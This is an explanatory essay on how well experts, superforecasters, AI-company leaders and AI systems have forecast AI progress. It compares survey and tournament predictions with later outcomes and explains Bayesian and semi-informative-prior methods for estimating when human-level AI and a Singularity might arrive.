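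In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Researchers surveyed that December still expected AI to take slightly longer to solve a long-open mathematical problem than the 2023 respondents had. Respondents had also expected AI to produce publishable theorems about twenty years after it could write a bestselling novel.

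Few other people forecast the event more accurately. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040, but that question also counted cases where AI substantially helped human mathematicians.

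For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, however, researchers gave later dates in 2023. Part of this shift comes from the method. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that machines might already have mastered, and respondents could hardly give a date in the past, so even a correct forecast could appear to slip. The forecasts for occupations are more informative. In 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for machines replacing surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants, but an earlier date for AI researchers. Together with the laundry example, this suggests that they had expected machines to take over physical work too soon and AI research too late.

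### Two readings of the misses

One reading is that experts cannot predict the dates of AI milestones at all. Their answers depend on how the question is worded, they disagree widely with one another, and their past predictions have been both too early and too late. On this view, the surveys don't support anyone's timeline, and 2042 is no better founded than 2027 or 2098.

On the other reading, the experts tend to predict progress too late. They expected progress in mathematics much later than it came, and they have moved their main date earlier in each new survey, so someone who deferred to them would have worried too little and prepared too late.

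The scored milestones exaggerate how cautious the forecasts were. In 2026, a forecast for 2054 can be scored only if the event has already happened, so every long-range forecast on the list looks too cautious. The 2016 forecasts whose dates have passed are a fairer test because they can also reveal events that are late, and they include errors in both directions.

A single surprise could also be bad luck. If the chance is the same every year, an event with a 50 per cent chance of happening within thirty years has about a 1 in 20 chance of happening within the first two. But Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the researchers had misjudged what AI could do in mathematics generally, not just on one or two famous problems.

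The surveys are poor at dating milestones, and their recent predictions about intellectual work have mostly been too late. There was some reason to add years to the dates in the older archive of individual predictions, because optimists are more likely to publish. That adjustment makes no sense for a survey that AI Impacts designed to reach people who had not volunteered a view.

People who deferred to the surveyed researchers would have had good reason to prepare for an early arrival if they considered more than the middle date, 2047, which on its own suggested there was plenty of time. The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four different wordings of that question produced similar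 answers, with one giving 10 per cent. By December 2024 the median on the general version of the question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent.

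## Tournaments that compare experts with proven forecasters

The researchers in these surveys know AI, but few of them have any record as forecasters. **Superforecasters** have such a record, but they are generalists rather than AI experts. They earned the name through high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events over fairly short periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

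If superforecasters also predict AI better than AI experts do, people should give more weight to track records and less to knowledge of the subject. Since 2022, researchers have asked both groups the same questions and compared their answers with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the whole century.

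*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after more debate everyone made new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts survey took about 16 minutes.

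By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI systems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
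| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Even the experts gave each result less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result about a 2.3% chance.

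The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four results, but the results are not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores. If the four results rise and fall together, they amount to little more than a single test, on which the outcome is only two to four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent overstates the experts' lead, making the full set about 65 times as likely on their figures.

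### Knowledge or optimism?

The experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters did not, or they may have expected more of technology in general. The climate questions help distinguish these explanations, because progress in that field was slower than people expected.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
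| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

This time the experts were further off, expecting 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Anyone who took the superforecasters' figures and assumed somewhat faster progress everywhere would, like the experts, have done better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

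Self-selection, rather than a cheerful temperament, could explain why the climate experts were hopeful, as it may explain the optimism of AGI researchers.

Someone who understands a technology should also be able to say which parts of it will advance fastest. Forecasters found this hard in an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. An analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Raising all the forecasts would have improved those on benchmarks but made the rest less accurate.

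So the 2022 results are weak evidence that the experts knew more about AI. Better evidence would come from questions where AI experts expected less progress than superforecasters and were right.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were nearly equal in accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public, who had neither a track record nor special knowledge, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

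### Simple rules did as well as people

Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two formulas that involve no judgement, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Similarly, in the studies of energy costs, models that extended past trends were usually more accurate than experts.

The formulas did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The Singularity would be a rapid break from the usual trend in economic growth, so a formula could do well on questions like these for decades and then miss it.

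Combining people's forecasts helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which trend to extend. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, quotes a team whose members disagreed about this. Those who expected advanced AI soon were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others took what the team called "the long view", noting that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time.

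For the next three years, the short trend was a better guide than the decades of missed dates for human-level AI, which were little help in predicting how a language model would score on an exam in 2025. The missed dates may be more relevant to predicting the date of human-level AI itself, which the resolved questions did not cover.

### Short-range accuracy and views of the long run

The organisers wanted to find out whether accuracy on the early questions could help identify whose views about the distant future to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link, but for now there is no basis for expecting the best short-range forecasters to judge the rest of the century better than other people.

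This leaves a large disagreement unresolved, because the two groups gave very different long-range forecasts. The table shows the medians that Hadshar reports.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom says by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
| Date of the first advanced AI system | 2060 | 2046 |
| World output jumps by more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |

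The organisers made Bostrom the judge of whether AGI exists so that the question would have a clear answer. To count as advanced, an AI system had to withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and learn a difficult video game. The growth question comes closest to the Singularity hypothesis. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

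The AI experts' figures are less reliable than they look. Only five of the experts answered the questions about Bostrom and growth. In a follow-up survey soon after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the growth question, and their median was 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the tournament.

The follow-up survey also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as a jump in world output of more than 15 per cent in a year. The experts' median forecast was a 15 per cent chance by 2070, three times the chance they gave the same event by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the chance by the later date cannot be lower. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a much smaller scale, with 3.8 per cent by 2070 and 3 per cent by 2100. Perhaps the experts thought about AI when answering one question and about economic history when answering the other.

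The superforecasters were more consistent there, but some of their answers were inconsistent too. The tournament included questions about some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. This gave a chance of about 35 per cent that developers could obtain enough computation by 2070, roughly nine times the probability the superforecasters gave to transformative AI itself.

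The two events are not quite the same, because having enough computation does not guarantee explosive growth. But a gap this wide suggests that the superforecasters did not believe the model, even when it used their own numbers. Their accuracy on three-year questions does not help us decide whether they were right to distrust it.

One way to make progress on the long-range dispute is to find related questions that will be answered sooner. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

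METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) applied a similar approach to the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. In this pilot study, experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. If tests showed AI systems doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median estimate was 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 18 per cent. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would not be very informative, since many already expected this result by 2027.

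The near-agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to settle the argument with evidence. In 2025, both groups thought that a threefold acceleration would probably not follow even if AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects. By November 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic was already about twofold.

### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the institute has asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel new questions each month. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

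The AI Impacts surveys draw a fresh set of respondents each time, so a change in the forecast date may only reflect a change in who answered. A panel can follow the same people as they change their minds. Sarma and colleagues think this could help separate real responses to evidence from noise and identify the experts who respond best.

The panel updated its AGI forecasts in April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming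 that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates sound earlier than they are because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Half of the remaining 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. That is much later than the 2042 date in the most recent AI Impacts survey, even though that survey's definition also covers physical work. Both the wording and the presence of economists and policy researchers on the panel probably contribute to the difference.

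The superforecasters were more conservative than AI experts in 2022, but by 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the panel's experts did. The superforecasters also changed their minds faster. In mid-2025 and in 2026, the panel's participants rated the effect AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

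The top of this scale is roughly what the Singularity hypothesis predicts. In 2026 the experts gave it an 11 per cent chance of happening by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Most participants had changed their estimates by less than a point, and 11 per cent had lowered theirs by more than that, so the panel was not simply reacting to events.

Actual developments outpaced several of the panel's short-range forecasts. The programming forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the figures on AI at work come from Todd, a panel member.

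| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed |
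| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. Scoring a forecast before its due date can only show that it was too low, as with the researchers' forecasts for mathematics. This objection doesn't apply to the figure for AI at work, because its date had passed.

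### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Perhaps people who expect human-level AI soon would have done better. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, tested this around the end of 2024 by asking its readers and followers to forecast the following year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Some 73 per cent of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

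| | Level at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
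| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted the scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly and were far off only on Cybench. Some had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny.

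The forecast for FrontierMath benefited from good timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model scored 24 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Without them, the survey's forecast would have been another underestimate.

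Revenue was the largest surprise, even for a group that was more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from that level, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents projected would have brought revenue to $19 billion at most, and it grew almost fivefold.

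Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, neither side of the long-range argument was clearly better at forecasting the next year or so.

Part of the reason is that people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects human-level AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI, so a correct forecast of a score would not show which of them was right.

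RE-Bench's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many jobs at once and millions of lines of code. AI systems outperformed the human experts on the benchmark in 2025, but people still did most of the research at AI companies. Anyone who treated RE-Bench as a measure of automated research would have expected an intelligence explosion to be under way by the end of that year.

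### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate.

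Todd also reports his own errors. When he joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2 to 4 per cent later takes it from 10 to 20 per cent, but he had been thinking of a rise from 10 to 12. Both are mistakes in extending a trend, so following the trend is less mechanical than the formulas in the 2022 tournament make it seem.

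Revenue again grew faster than even optimists expected. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. AI 2027 put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's ranking deserves some caution. Company leaders did not answer the same questions as the panel, and his rule gives their predictions up to three times the stated time to come true. He also chose a period in which AI progress sped up, which makes anyone who leans towards high forecasts look accurate. The climate experts of 2022 also leaned high, and their forecasts did poorly.

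The leaders predicted the effects of AI less accurately than its abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that whole categories of jobs could vanish, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted heavy job losses among office workers. In The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, Altman admits he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave both men a reason to sound less alarming. But the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI.

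Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little change in GDP or employment so soon. The people who best predicted the technical progress were therefore not the best at predicting its consequences, and judging the Singularity hypothesis requires forecasts of both.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now rival skilled human forecasters on short-range questions. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark,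 though that benchmark last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on an estimate of how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions only require looking things up, and that the systems may be repackaging betting-market prices. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. The evidence is also weaker for conditional questions, such as whether human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and experts believe they still trail the best superforecasters.

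## Combining scientific judgement with the record

The tournaments gave no good reason to trust only AI experts or only people with strong track records, so it makes sense to combine the science and the record in one estimate. The standard way to do this is Bayes's rule, a theorem about how far new evidence should change a probability. The starting probability comes from the record, and the scientific evidence then raises or lowers it.

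### Bayes's rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 raises the odds that the claim is true from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent.

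Evidence that both sides expect equally has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds between their views, however striking it looks. For example, AI's small effect on economic output in 2026 fits both the view that an explosion is coming and the view that AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly.

Asking for the ratio can also reveal a disagreement. In the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson wrote that the intact stars we see weakly suggest that aliens don't eat stars. A reader asked how likely we would be to see stars being eaten with and without star-eating aliens within radio range. Another reader suggested 99 per cent and 1 per cent. On those figures, seeing only intact stars is 99 times as probable if there are no such aliens within range, which makes it strong evidence.

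### A worked example

People have tried to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, and have not succeeded. This record alone can provide a starting probability for human-level AI. The method below follows *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021).

Suppose that every year of research has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failure is then a reason to think the problem harder. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

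1/(*b* + 1 + *n*)

The number *b* expresses how hard the problem looked at the outset. Before anyone has tried, *n* is zero, so the first year's chance is 1/(*b* + 1). In Laplace's rule of succession, *b* is 1, so the first year's chance is one half.

To find the chance of success within the next *m* years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each of them:

(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

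Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

The record to 2026 contains 70 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 10/81 chance of success in the ten years to 2036, or about 12 per cent. If the first year's chance is instead set at 1 in 300, *b* is 299 and the ten-year chance is 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent.

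The two answers differ because decades of missed dates are strong evidence against the view that success would come quickly, but only weak evidence against the view that the problem would take centuries. Someone who began with Laplace's rule has had to cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Someone who began with 1 in 300 has cut it only to 1 in 370, since 70 years of failure is roughly what they expected.

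The next step is to update these odds using the scientific evidence. Suppose that what we know about current AI systems is ten times as probable if human-level AI is less than ten years away as it is otherwise. Odds of 10 to 71 then become 100 to 71, a probability of 58 per cent, and odds of 10 to 369 become 100 to 369, or 21 per cent. The table shows the results for other likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from Laplace's rule | Starting from 1 in 300 |
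|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 12% | 2.6% |
| ⅓ | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 21% |
| 30 | 81% | 45% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% |

In every row, the odds in the middle column are about five times those in the right column. Two people who agree completely about the science will still differ by that factor as long as they keep their starting assumptions.

The likelihood ratio needs as much judgement as the starting assumption. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis about twelve years after machines could do every task, so by their reckoning the proof should be a strong sign that human-level AI is close. But someone might think that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check every step, and that progress there is weak evidence that AI could run a company or a laboratory. That person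 would choose a ratio much closer to 1. Choosing between these ratios takes a theory of how AI abilities develop, and the 70 years of failure can't provide one.

### How Davidson chose his starting point

Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, rejected Laplace's rule because it is absurdly optimistic about the early years, giving a 91 per cent chance of success within the first decade. The figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. It rises to 99 per cent if each attempt lasts a month and falls to 83 per cent if each lasts two years.

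He called his alternative a **semi-informative prior**. A prior is a probability held before considering particular evidence, and his was semi-informative because it used common sense and historical comparisons but ignored how AI works. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He looked for a first-year chance in four reference classes.

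| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or perhaps 1 in 300 | Weakly |
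| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The central figure implies a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century of work. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

He also had to decide what to count as an attempt. Counting each calendar year as one would ignore the growth since 1956 in the number of people working on AI and in their computing power. He therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Because he expected both to grow quickly, the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. The table gives his estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

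| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count around the time computing power comparable to that of the brain first became affordable. A forecaster who thinks earlier attempts had no real chance can ignore their failure.

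Davidson combined these versions, giving 10 per cent weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35). He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent.

Much of that fall comes from the approaching deadline, as the simple formula shows. At the end of 2020, with 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. The 2.6 per cent for 2026 is 10/379, which differs only in the number of years left. Over 16 years from 2026, the chance would still be 4.2 per cent.

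Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to doubt very early dates, but cannot by itself justify putting the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 much below 5 per cent. A sceptic who went lower must have believed before the research began that building AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### The critics

A reader defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader argued that the scientists at Dartmouth were wildly optimistic, so a high first-year chance might fairly represent what informed people believed in 1956. The reader also suspected Davidson of counting the same failure twice. Davidson had lowered the first-year chance because AGI is "highly ambitious", but perhaps we know this only because 65 years of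 work failed to produce it.

Davidson answered that a machine able to automate nearly all labour would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too. His examples of quick and dramatic technical progress had taken more than 50 years on average, and they left out the projects that failed. But he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative. This matters because raising the first-year chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 about doubles the simple formula's estimate for the next ten years, to 5.6 per cent.

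Others doubted the model itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the work, explains that the model treats the development of AGI as a series of trials like coin tosses. Real research builds on itself, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because success became less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. This version did not assume a known number of missing achievements. If several independent ones were still missing, the chance could be far lower.

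Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked academics to review Davidson's work. Its *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* lists them as Robin Hanson, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), written about a draft, Hanson worried mainly that such a simple model is least reliable about unusually early arrival, which is what Davidson wanted to estimate. If the true distribution is clustered around some later date, a curve that falls steadily from 1956 will be most wrong at the early end.

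Hájek and Strasser objected that the draft's central figure, 7.3 per cent, was too precise given how vague the question and the inputs were. They preferred a wider range or no exact probability.

Halpern thought that a single probability conceals how little anyone knows. A coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half, but we may want to bet on them differently. Davidson replied with an example. Suppose that four of five equally weighted models say AGI is far away and one says it is near. Money spent on safety research returns 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while keeping the money returns 1 either way. The research returns 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises the expected return keeps the money. Someone who minimises the largest possible regret pays for the research, because the regret is 2 for wrongly keeping the money and 1 for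 wrongly spending it. The second person could not have made this comparison if someone had first averaged the five models into one.

These criticisms are reasons to use Davidson's framework to work out what a starting assumption implies, rather than to treat its output as an authoritative prediction. Readers can also use it to check whether someone's stated assumptions lead to their stated conclusion.

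### Nielsen's three steps

Davidson's method estimates when human-level AI will arrive, but the Singularity hypothesis also concerns what happens next. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, covered the whole chain by multiplying three probabilities:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: given A, those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
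- C: given B, the world changes beyond recognition.

Nielsen asked how high or low a reasonable person could set the values without claiming more insight into brains and computers than anyone had, rather than arguing for particular values. For this he relied on another kind of record, the evidence that people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

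| | A | B, given A | C, given B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sceptic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen thought the low end was striking because even someone who took the most sceptical reasonable position at every step would give the Singularity a 1 in 500 chance, which is too high to dismiss.

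A reader worried that this reasoning would give a substantial probability to anything we know little about, such as a teapot in orbit around Saturn. Nielsen replied that we know a good deal about whether such a teapot exists, because only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and engineers control their weight so tightly that they would notice a teapot on board. Middling probabilities are for questions where we lack such knowledge.

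Another objection, harder to answer, is that the estimate depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. A reader proposed a further step between B and C, that the machines would take an interest in the physical world instead of going off into virtual worlds of their own. If this splits one step into two and each gets Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9, their combined range is 0.04 to 0.81. The sceptic's total then falls from 0.2 per cent to 0.04 per cent without any new evidence about AI.

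Nielsen answered, correctly, that his equation is an identity, true however one divides the steps. If the chance of C given B is 0.2, splitting that step in two must give two larger numbers that multiply to 0.2. But people who give every step a cautious-looking number don't raise the numbers when they split a step, so their answer depends on how many steps they list. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later chances should have been higher.

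A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. One reader pointed out that software as intelligent as a person could transform the world without becoming any smarter, because people could copy it and run it faster. Hanson's economic forecast describes this route. Nielsen's total covers only the route through B.

The method is still useful for finding which step matters most. Developments since 2011 bear mainly on A. If human-level AI became certain and the other two ranges stayed the same, the total would still run from 2 to 81 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement would then be about whether AI can keep improving itself, and estimates of the returns to research effort are more relevant to that question than any forecast of a date. The worked example also estimates only the chance of human-level AI, which it puts at 21 per cent within ten years. Combining that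 figure with Nielsen's range for B gives only a 2 to 19 per cent chance that such AI arrives by then and goes on to improve itself rapidly.

### Using several models

In 2013, Muehlhauser proposed **model combination and adjustment** as a way to avoid reference class tennis. A forecaster uses several models, which may include different reference classes, trends and causal accounts, instead of arguing over which single comparison is correct. The forecaster weights each model by how well it seems to fit the case, combines the estimates, and adjusts the result for anything important missing from all the models.

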